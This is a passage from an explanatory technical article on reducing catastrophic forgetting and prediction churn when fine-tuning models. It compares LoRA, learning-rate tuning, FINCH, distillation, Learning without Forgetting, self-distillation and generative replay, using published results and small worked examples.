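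The advantage did not extend to every kind of data. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, LoRA scored 22.4% on programming even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning, although it scored higher on the old tests (61.7% against 54.5%). After training on mathematical web pages, both methods scored about 61% on the old tests, but full fine-tuning scored 29.3% on school mathematics problems and LoRA only 20.3%. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA could offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics. They also found that the changes made by full fine-tuning on code had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, which may explain why LoRA learned less.

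Later work confirmed that a low rank does not always prevent forgetting. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) found that in some settings LoRA adds strong new patterns that align poorly with those in the original weights, and that these patterns increase forgetting. Sliwa and colleagues therefore applied an EWC-style penalty to the adapters alone. The penalty adds little overhead because the adapters are small, and it worked with a small amount of substitute data in place of the original pretraining data. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on mathematics, it gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than several other methods.

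B is zero at the start, so changing A has no effect on the model's output, and the Fisher information for A is zero. An EWC penalty calculated at that point protects only B, and its estimates of which entries of B matter become less accurate as A changes.

### Learning rates

A lower learning rate also reduces how far the weights move in a given number of steps. In the two-weight example, this only delays the damage. Every step on the new example changes both weights by the same amount, so training moves them toward (2, 1) at any rate that doesn't overshoot. In a deep network, the gradients change direction as the weights move, so different learning rates can lead to quite different models.

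Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate could greatly reduce the loss of general abilities while keeping similar performance in the new domain. None of the methods they tried, including the smaller learning rate, a distance penalty and LoRA, removed the loss in every case.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) measured this trade-off when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on a set of old tasks. Smaller batches give the model more updates in one pass through the data, so it can still learn when each update is small.

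Developers usually choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. On chemistry questions, this raised the model's score by 36.8 points and lowered its average on the old tasks by 8.5. When Joshi and colleagues chose the settings based on both scores, the model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost only 1.4 on the old tasks. But on bar exam questions, even with the best overall setting, the model gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on the old tasks. When they limited that loss to 3 points, the gain dropped to 7.3.

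Tuning for both scores requires more testing, but perhaps not much more. Joshi and colleagues found that three old benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine in their main experiments. A simple search that lowered the learning rate whenever the old score fell by more than 2 points tried four settings instead of 21 and found the best one for two of the three tasks.

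*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* introduced a method called FINCH, which changes the learning rate during training. It relies on an upper bound for the rise in the old loss in a single step. With η for the learning rate, L for the loss on the current batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ for constants that depend on the network,

rise in old loss ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

The change in the probability of an old answer depends on the size of the step, which is the learning rate times the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient can be no larger than a constant times √L, where L is the loss, because a low loss means the model's probabilities are already close to the targets. FINCH therefore makes the learning rate proportional to 1/√L, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and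 caps the rate.

The bound covers the worst case and does not depend on whether the new gradient conflicts with the old task, so the evidence for FINCH has to come from experiments. The table shows results for two language models that learned facts about 200 invented authors. The changes on old tasks are averages over four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: change on old tasks | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Llama 3 8B: change on old tasks |
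|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
| Distance penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 points | 82.8% | −6.4 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 points | 82.0% | −5.3 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

Across both models and three kinds of task, FINCH reduced the total drop in scores on the old benchmarks from 61.9 points to 3.9, about 93%. But on a test of whether Qwen's stated confidence matched its accuracy, the error still rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after standard fine-tuning.

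Each baseline in the comparison was the version that did best on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues found that choosing versions this way causes avoidable forgetting. A fixed learning rate between the standard and small ones might have narrowed the gap. The small rate did much worse here than in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a model has to change more to memorise unfamiliar names than to improve a skill it already partly has.

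Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that would not require testing on old tasks. They measured how far the weights moved during training in three ways, but found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Distance was also a poor guide in one case from the FINCH experiments. WiSE-FT, which averages the old weights with the fine-tuned ones, brings the weights closer to their old values, yet with this method Qwen's average on the old benchmarks fell by 15.7 points, more than after standard fine-tuning.

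## Keeping the new predictions close to the old ones

Limiting how far the weights move controls a model's answers only indirectly. When the old input in the two-weight example was (2, 1), the weights (−1, 4) were much further from the old weights than the weights (2, 1) were, yet they preserved the old prediction exactly. Limiting how far the outputs move is more direct, and it addresses both forgetting and churn. If the old and new models give the same answer to an input, that input adds no churn, and the new model can't have lost a correct answer to it.

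The usual method adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L_new(θ) + μ × average over inputs x of KL( old(x) ‖ new(x) )

Here old(x) and new(x) are the probabilities the old and new models give for input x, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The inputs need no labels because the old model supplies the targets. If the output is a single number, as in the two-weight example, a squared difference can replace the KL divergence.

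In the original version of that example, holding the output at 1 for the old input (1, 0) fixes the first weight at 1. The new example then sets the second weight to 2, and the weights (1, 2) fit both examples. But a team that has lost its old data, including the input (1, 0), has to apply the penalty to other inputs.

### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used the new task's own images. Their method adds a task to an image classifier in three steps:

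1. Run the old model on every new image and store the probabilities it gives to the old labels.
2. Add an output layer for the new labels and train that layer alone.
3. Train the whole network so that the new layer predicts the new labels while the old layer reproduces the stored probabilities.

The separate output layers prevent a conflict between the two targets. In the two-weight example, the old output for the new input (1, 1) is 1 and the new label is 3, and a single output can't match both.

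Li and Hoiem took the square root of each probability and rescaled the results to add up to 1 before comparing the old layer's output with the stored probabilities. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely labels count for more. Other reasonable ways of comparing the outputs worked almost as well.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a classifier called AlexNet lost on its old task.

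| Old task | New task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Training on old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Objects | Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Scenes | Bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Objects | Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The method also usually matched or beat fine-tuning on the new task. It gave a better trade-off than a penalty on the distance between old and new weights. Li and Hoiem suggest this is because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output.

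Learning without Forgetting worked less well with VGG, a larger network. When VGG learned to recognize bird species, its score on object recognition fell by 8.2 points with this method, 18.1 with fine-tuning and only 0.2 when training included the old data.

### The choice of inputs

The result for handwritten digits shows the main limit of this approach. Digits look nothing like photographs of objects, so matching the network's old outputs on digits does little to preserve its outputs on photographs.

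A badly chosen input can even make forgetting worse. Suppose the two-weight model has to fit the new example while keeping its old output of 0 on the input (0, 1). The second weight must then stay at 0, so the first must rise to 3.

| Input on which the output is held fixed | New weights | Prediction for the old input (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 0), the old input | (1, 2) | 1 |

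Holding the output fixed on (0, 1) keeps the second weight constant, so the whole change must come from the first weight, which determines the old prediction.

Using inputs from the old domains avoids this problem. A voice-assistant team that has deleted its labelled training data may still receive requests about recipes and music, and it could train the new parser to match the old one's predictions on them. If it receives no such requests, it could apply the penalty to text that the model generates, which is a form of replay.

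### Relabelling examples to reduce churn

Teams that retrain on all their data have suitable inputs, but their models still churn. Cormier and colleagues proposed changing the training labels to pull the new model towards the old one's predictions. In their method, the correct label y is +1 or −1, and the old model gives a score f(x) whose sign is its answer. The new training target is

- α f(x) + (1 − α) y, if the old model was right
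- ε y, if the old model was wrong

The developer chooses α and ε between 0 and 1. Suppose the label is +1 and both settings are 0.5. If the old score was 0.4, the target is 0.7, halfway between the old score and the label. If the old score was −0.4, the target is 0.5, which has the correct sign but is closer to the old score than the full label is. A larger α reduces churn but also makes the new model less responsive to useful changes.

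Cormier and colleagues also prepared the first model for later updates. Before launch, they trained 30 models in sequence, each on a random 80% of the examples and with a few input features removed. Each model's training targets pulled it towards the previous model's predictions. The random changes imitated future updates, so the launched model's predictions should change little after real ones. On three public datasets, the approach reduced churn without harming accuracy.

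### Distillation as a limit on churn

*Churn Reduction via Distillation*, by Heinrich Jiang and colleagues at Google, starts from the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping churn below a chosen limit. Counting changed answers gives no useful gradient, so the paper measures churn by the average KL divergence of the new model from the old one.

For a given input, let p be the true probabilities of the possible answers, g the old model's probabilities and h the new model's. With a penalty of strength μ on churn, the best h minimises, apart from a constant,

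−Σ (p_i + μ g_i) ln h_i

This is a cross-entropy against a mixture of p and g, so the best h is that mixture, rescaled to add up to 1:

h = λp + (1 − λ)g, where λ = 1/(1 + μ)

A stricter limit on churn means a larger μ and a smaller λ. Nobody knows p, but the training labels are samples from it, so training on the target λ × label + (1 − λ) × old probabilities leads to the same h. This is ordinary distillation with the old model as the teacher. A developer can try several values of λ and keep the most accurate model that meets the limit. The exact result assumes that the new model can produce any set of probabilities, and the limit applies to KL divergence, not the share of changed answers.

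Suppose the true probabilities of two answers are 0.4 and 0.6, but the old model gives 0.7 and 0.3 and so chooses the wrong one. The new model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7 − 0.3λ, which falls below 0.5 only if λ is greater than 2/3. With λ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the new model still chooses the wrong answer.

Distillation thus preserves old errors along with old correct answers, which is its second main limit. Confident errors are the hardest to correct. If the old model had given the wrong answer a probability of 0.95, λ would have to exceed about 0.82 to correct it.

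Jiang and colleagues tested an update from 1,000 to 2,000 training examples. They tried several settings of each method and reported the lowest churn among the settings that were at least as accurate as training from scratch. The table gives some of the results, averaged over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Training from scratch | 2016 relabelling method | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 6.3% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
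| Electricity market | 18.2% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Letters | 23.0% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
| Images of clothing | 18.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% |

For the network sizes in the main comparison, distillation had the lowest churn on all 12 tabular datasets and all 12 image datasets. Across all network sizes, it had the lowest churn in 84% of the combinations in each group. When the old model had been trained on only 100 examples, it did so in about half, perhaps because such a model is a poor teacher. Choosing settings by their test results doesn't explain distillation's advantage. It makes any method with settings to tune look better, but the relabelling method had 27 combinations of settings to choose from and distillation only nine.

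The relabelling method does worse because it ignores the old model's probabilities whenever its top answer differs from the label. Suppose the old model is already perfect and correctly gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For 40% of such inputs the label will be the second answer, and the method treats these as old mistakes. With α and ε both set to 1, the average target is

0.6 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.36, 0.64)

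The new model therefore switches to the less likely answer. With distillation, the average target stays at (0.6, 0.4) for any λ. Other values of α and ε can reduce the error, but the developer has to find them. Jiang and colleagues also tested this by replacing distilled labels with true ones for more and more of the old model's mistakes, and the results got steadily worse.

### Methods aimed at negative flips

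Users rarely object when an update corrects a mistake, so a penalty on every change is stricter than necessary. In 2021 Yan and colleagues introduced positive-congruent training, which distils more strongly from the old model on examples that the old model got right. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), each example gets a basic weight α, plus an extra weight β if the old model's answer was correct. Xie and colleagues studied the problem in language processing in 2021, and in 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues proposed MUSCLE, a distillation method for updating large language models.

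Ricci and colleagues studied updates that add new classes to an image classifier. More classes leave less room between them, so the updated model can misclassify a photograph that the old model classified correctly. Their method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. The old classes have to outscore the new ones despite the bonus, so the network learns wider margins for them. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new classes, the method also distils from two teachers, the old model and a second model trained normally on all the classes.

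They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the old model on 50 of the classes and each new model from scratch on all 100. The table includes their own runs of positive-congruent training and of ELODI, which distils from eight separately trained new models as well as the old one. The flip rates are shares of the test images in the old classes. The paper doesn't report positive flips or errors on new classes, but readers can calculate both from its other figures.

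| Method | Negative flips | Positive flips | Error on old classes | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 6.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Positive-congruent training | 11.9% | 5.8% | 39.4% | 38.1% |
| ELODI | 10.6% | 5.9% | 38.0% | 38.9% |
| Margin-preserving training | 9.3% | 8.2% | 34.3% | 42.8% |

Positive-congruent training prevented some negative flips but also some corrections, even though it gives extra weight to correct answers. Margin-preserving training had the fewest negative flips and the most corrections, but its error on new classes was five points higher than with ordinary training. The negative flip rate doesn't include these errors because the old model had no correct answers on those classes.

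Ricci and colleagues say that the method does not simply sacrifice accuracy on the new classes. The overall error did fall slightly, but losses on new classes offset most of the improvement on old ones. They found the same trade-off when they fine-tuned only the final layer of a larger pretrained model. Negative flips fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, while the error on new classes rose from 19.8% to 23.9%.

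A team can also set a firm limit on negative flips. Zhang (2026) reports in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* that Xie and colleagues first wrote the problem this way, then relaxed it into training with a distillation term. Zhang applied such a limit to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and must learn to choose "none of the above" when no option fits. One existing method lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but it turned 62 correct answers wrong and 41 wrong answers correct.

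Zhang left the model unchanged and added a filter that replaces an answer with "none of the above" when a separate score is low. Zhang set the score threshold using other questions, on which the filter could lose at most 0.5% of the correct answers. In the test, the filter lost eight correct answers and raised the share of correct abstentions from 54.6% to 74.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on abstention reached 87.5% but lost 140 correct answers. The filter can't correct wrong answers to answerable questions.

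### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

These methods assume that a model forgets less if its outputs stay close to the old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the stronger claim that the KL divergence between the old and new models predicts forgetting, even when the divergence is measured only on inputs from the new task.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In a comparison of the two, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting for the same improvement on the new task.

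To find out why, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so "8" was an acceptable answer for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both kinds of training. Three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, which fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that distance between weights was not a useful warning sign. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

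The digit task has many correct solutions, some much closer to the old model than others. Suppose the old model sees a 4, for which any even digit is a correct answer, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.6 to odd digits. The closest correct solution gives odd digits zero probability and rescales "4" and "8" to 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the old model, with the new model first, is 0.92, compared with 1.20 for always answering "4" and 2.30 for always answering "8". Reinforcement learning tends towards the closest solution because it reweights answers the model already gives, whereas supervised training can lead to any correct solution, depending on the labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels to minimise the divergence, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

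Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. The correlation between the two was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The table compares supervised fine-tuning on the old model's own correct answers with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. Losses are in percentage points on other tasks.

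| Model and new task | Own answers: KL | Own answers: loss | Larger model's answers: KL | Larger model's answers: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
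| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

In four of the six rows, the model with the larger divergence forgot less, though some of the differences are small. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. The very large values for arithmetic suggest that the divergence adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers would give larger values. This could also have lowered the overall correlation.

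Within every task, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. KL divergence therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning in both papers, but Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to trust it for choosing between two supervised runs. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a shift in the model's predictions on new inputs should damage old abilities.

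Reinforcement learning seems to protect models from forgetting even without a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They attribute the protection to on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model generates during training. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, before training, did not give this protection.

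### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but a team may have only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on-policy from such examples. The same language model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and an example answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

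The teacher can be accurate while staying fairly close to the old model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B got 42% of the questions right without example answers and 100% with them. The perfect score is less impressive because the model had seen the answers, but the researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the old model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

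In another experiment, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Self-distillation gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions, against 80% for supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required the new facts but did not mention them directly, self-distillation scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning scored 80%.

Self-distillation was the only method tested on tool use, chemistry and medicine that improved the new skill without significant losses on general benchmarks. A model trained on all three skills in turn kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost them with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, which may have exaggerated the forgetting from supervised fine-tuning.

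Self-distillation can also preserve a model's reasoning style. Olmo-3-7B-Think writes out long chains of reasoning, but the medical training data contained none. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, the average response was 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used 2.5 times the computation. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. With a three-billion-parameter model, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions, but it did four points better with seven billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. By contrast, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between the two methods when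 a model learns a single task.

Staying close to the old model makes some changes difficult. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble teaching a model to write out its reasoning if it did not already do so. The student also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", which made sense only for the teacher. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely stopped the copying.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because using a frozen copy of the old model as the teacher gave worse results. The method therefore keeps each step small but doesn't directly limit the total distance from the old model, and some forgetting remained. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original method as the maximum-plasticity choice, because it trains the student to match the teacher completely. *iSDFT* treats the teacher's influence as something a developer can reduce.

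## Replaying examples that a model generates

Rehearsal means mixing old examples and their labels into the new training data. A team without the old data can try to generate replacements, which are judged against real examples.

### Rehearsal with stored examples

Sanders and Harang trace rehearsal to a 1995 paper by Anthony Robins, in which a network learned each new item alongside three old ones. In their own malware detector, the benefit of rehearsal depended on how much extra training they allowed. When they limited each pass to four million files, every old file replaced a new one. Results were far better when they added old files without removing new ones, but training on an equal mixture of old and new then took twice as long.

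Random sampling spends much of this effort on examples that the new model still gets right. Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, proposed rehearsing more of the examples that fine-tuning has broken. They call these "collateral damage", and for classifiers the term means the same as negative flips. Finding them all would require running the new model on all the old data. Their method, mix-cd, instead sorts the old data into groups, such as languages, and estimates the damage in each group k from the examples it has already rehearsed:

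estimated damage = u_k / n_k

Here n_k is the number of examples rehearsed from the group, and u_k is the number of negative flips among them. If 12 of 100 rehearsed calling requests are negative flips but only 3 of 100 recipe requests are, the method becomes four times as likely to pick a given calling request as a given recipe request. Counting the flips takes almost no extra computation, because training already runs the model on these examples.

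Bai and colleagues tested mix-cd on sentence classification, question answering and translation. In all three, it gave a better trade-off between old and new tasks than random rehearsal with the same total computation. Methods that ran the model on extra examples to find the most useful ones did no better than random choice, because the search used computation that could have gone into training.

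Privacy is a better reason to give up rehearsal than storage, which is rarely a good one because it costs about two cents per gigabyte, according to Bai and colleagues. Thandiackal, Portenier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* that the law may restrict the use of medical records and other personal data. Teams that fine-tune a released language model often can't rehearse its original training data because they never had it.

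### A generator and a solver

Robins also proposed pseudorehearsal, which replaces the old data with made-up inputs paired with the network's own responses to them. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) states that random noise is a good enough input for tasks as simple as pairing binary patterns. Harder tasks need inputs that resemble the old ones.

The two-weight example shows why. The old input is (1, 0). The new model has to fit the new example exactly while keeping its outputs on the replayed inputs as close as possible to the old model's.

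| Replayed input | New weights | Prediction for the old input (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a perfect copy | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 0.2), a slightly wrong copy | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 |
| Many random inputs | (2, 1) | 2 |

Replaying random inputs penalises changes to the weights equally in every direction, so it has the same effect as the plain distance penalty and leads to the same wrong answer.

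Shin and colleagues trained a second network to produce realistic inputs. Their method, Deep Generative Replay, pairs this generator with a solver, the network that does the actual task. The generator is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that another network can't tell from real ones. For each new task, the method works as follows:

1. Keep frozen copies of the old generator and the old solver.
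2. Produce images with the old generator and label them with the old solver.
3. Train the new generator on a mixture of these images and the new task's images.
4. Train the new solver on the same mixture, using the true labels for the new images and the old solver's answers for the generated ones.

With r for the weight given to the new task, the new solver minimises

r × (loss on new examples) + (1 − r) × (loss on generated examples)

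Shin and colleagues first checked how much accuracy a solver loses when it learns only from generated data. They trained one solver on real handwritten digits and then four more in a chain, each on data produced by the previous generator and solver. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the last.

They then taught a network the ten digits two at a time. With ordinary training, it completely forgot the earlier digits, and replaying random noise did not help. Replaying generated images worked nearly as well as replaying real old ones. The method lost some accuracy when they repeated the experiment with photographs of house numbers, and they acknowledged that its performance depends heavily on the quality of the generator.

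Generated images also improved Learning without Forgetting, which trains a network to match the old model's outputs on the new task's images. When a network trained on house numbers was then trained on handwritten digits, matching the old model's outputs on generated house numbers preserved most of its accuracy on the first task.

### Generating weights as well as data

In Deep Generative Replay, the old solver's labels may be wrong, and the new solver then learns the errors. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2019) used generated examples without labels in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting for Continual Learning via Model Adaptation*. They were also concerned that a single set of weights has to compromise between tasks, so they made some of the solver's weights depend on the input.

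Their system first compresses an input into a short code. A second network, the parameter generator, turns the code into some of the solver's weights, and the solver combines these with weights that all inputs share. To produce replay examples, the system decodes random codes into artificial inputs. A penalty then discourages changes in the outputs of the solver's layers on those inputs:

Σ ‖R_new(x′) − R_old(x′)‖

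R stands for the layer outputs, and the sum runs over the generated inputs x′. The penalty also covers changes in the parameter generator, because the weights it produces affect R.

The table compares the average accuracy of this method and Deep Generative Replay after the last task.

| Data and number of tasks | Deep Generative Replay | Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 tasks | 90.0% | 96.5% |
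| Handwritten digits, 5 tasks | 75.5% | 81.7% |
| Small photographs, 2 tasks | 65.1% | 69.5% |
| Small photographs, 5 tasks | 31.1% | 40.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 2 tasks | 88.4% | 94.7% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 5 tasks | 63.7% | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the generated weights. In a separate test on two groups of digits, replay with labels gave 88.2% accuracy, the penalty without labels gave 91.0%, and adding generated weights raised this to 96.1%. Like distillation, the penalty still preserves the old solver's errors.

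Hu and colleagues report that their method took up to 25% longer to train than Deep Generative Replay. Their generator needed about an eighth of the memory of the 60,000 digit images it replaced. But the photographs it generated were too noisy to use, and it couldn't reproduce text exactly. For the photo and text datasets, the researchers instead generated features, the internal values that a separate, fixed network computes from an input.

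### Errors that build up from task to task

Deep Generative Replay moves part of the forgetting problem into the generator, which also has to learn new tasks without losing old ones. After the first update, the generator learns the old tasks only from the previous generator's images, so errors can build up with each update. If each update spoiled 5% of the remaining usable images, about 60% would be left after ten updates and 8% after fifty.

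*Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) tested a version of the method on 100 digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels in a different order. It beat the other methods for the first ten tasks, but its accuracy fell quickly after about fifteen. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, learned ten at a time, it failed even when it was given the group of ten that each photograph came from.

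Poor images were less of a problem for ordinary digits. Replacing the generator with a tiny one that drew crude digits lowered accuracy only moderately. When the network had to tell all ten digits apart, replaying a single generated image for every 128 new ones still beat all the methods without replay. The researchers suggest that keeping an ability is easier than learning it. Consistent with this, small amounts of replay, or crude images, worked much less well when the researchers reset the network's weights before each task.

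Later systems simplified what the generator had to produce. Van de Ven and colleagues replayed internal representations instead of images. Thandiackal and colleagues still generated images, but trained the generator to reproduce only the features that the classifier used. Their network first learned 100 bird species, then ten more in each of ten updates.

| Training | Final accuracy on all 200 species |
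|---|---|
| Full method | 61.2% |
| Old images kept similar, but without the check on their features | 56.2% |
| Features checked, but old images free to change | 41.8% |
| All the data at once | 75.4% |

Without the check on features, the generated birds grew blurrier with each update. Even the full method scored 14 points lower than training on all the data. Image generators also take a long time to train, which *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* calls the main disadvantage of the approach.

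### Language models as their own generators

A language model doesn't need a separate generator, because it can produce text like the text it learned from. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained a small version of GPT-2 both to answer questions and to write complete examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. Before each new task, the model wrote examples of earlier tasks, and the researchers mixed these into the new training data.

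The second kind of training would matter for a voice assistant, because a parser that has only learned to turn requests into commands can't write new requests to use as replay examples.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including translating questions into database queries. After the last task, the average score was 51.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 74.3% with generated examples equal to 20% of the new data. The same number of real examples gave 76.0%, and training on all five tasks together gave 76.6%.

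Old tasks can disappear from the generated text. If generated examples equal 1% of the new data, the first task makes up about 1% of the mixture during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third, because the model generates examples in the proportions it last trained on. Sun and colleagues gave each task its own marker so that they could request equal numbers of examples. But *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning* (2022) reports that the model did not always write an example of the requested task. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) adds that generating examples and solving tasks may compete for the model's limited capacity.

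Larger language models can write such examples without special training. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) showed the original model two examples from an old task and had it write more. They then had the latest version of the model rewrite the answers, and used clustering to select a varied set for replay. After learning ten tasks in turn with this method, Llama 2 7B had an average score of 63.2 for overlap with the reference answers. Rehearsal with 10% of the real old data gave at most 61.5, training on all the tasks together gave 64.7, and ordinary fine-tuning gave 17.3.

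One likely reason generated examples beat real ones is that the rewritten answers come from the model itself, so training on them changes it less than training on the dataset's answers does. The method needs a few examples to start from. Huang and colleagues used 1% of the old data, or 20 examples per task, and suggest that people could write similar ones by hand.

### Matching the old model on its own text

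Marek and colleagues removed the need for examples altogether. They sampled text from a frozen copy of the old model and added a term to the training loss:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

Here λ sets the strength of the replay. For L_replay they tried both ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text and the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. For text x sampled from the old model, the two are closely related:

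KL(old ‖ new) = average of [ log old(x) − log new(x) ]

The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, so the divergence and the next-token loss, −log new(x), have the same average gradient.

The gradients on individual samples differ, though. Suppose both models give "make a call" a probability of 0.9 and "look up a call" 0.1. The KL gradient is zero because the probabilities match. With next-token loss, the gradient with respect to the two scores is the probabilities minus the target, which is (−0.1, 0.1) when the sample is "make a call" and (0.9, −0.9) when it is "look up a call". These gradients average to zero over many samples, but each one still moves the weights.

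The simplest experiment used a language model with two million weights. It learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1,000. Each problem was a short string such as

`add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6`

With ordinary training, the model forgot each task as it learned the next, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network had, but with replay it could still do all of them. This was an easy case because the model could generate problems from earlier tasks that looked exactly like its training data.

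The next experiment was closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its mathematics but worsened its predictions of the original text. A KL penalty prevented most of this decline, whether they applied it to real pretraining text or to the model's own samples. Using next-token loss instead worked almost as well.

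In this experiment, low-rank adapters (LoRA) learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, whereas Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA usually forgot less. All the methods used the same low learning rate, and LoRA often needs a higher one, so this comparison may understate how well LoRA can do.

For the Verilog experiment, they used Llama 3.2 1B, an instruction-tuned model. They prompted it with only the marker that begins every pretraining document, and it generated text such as the opening of a medical paper, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 Verilog examples and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

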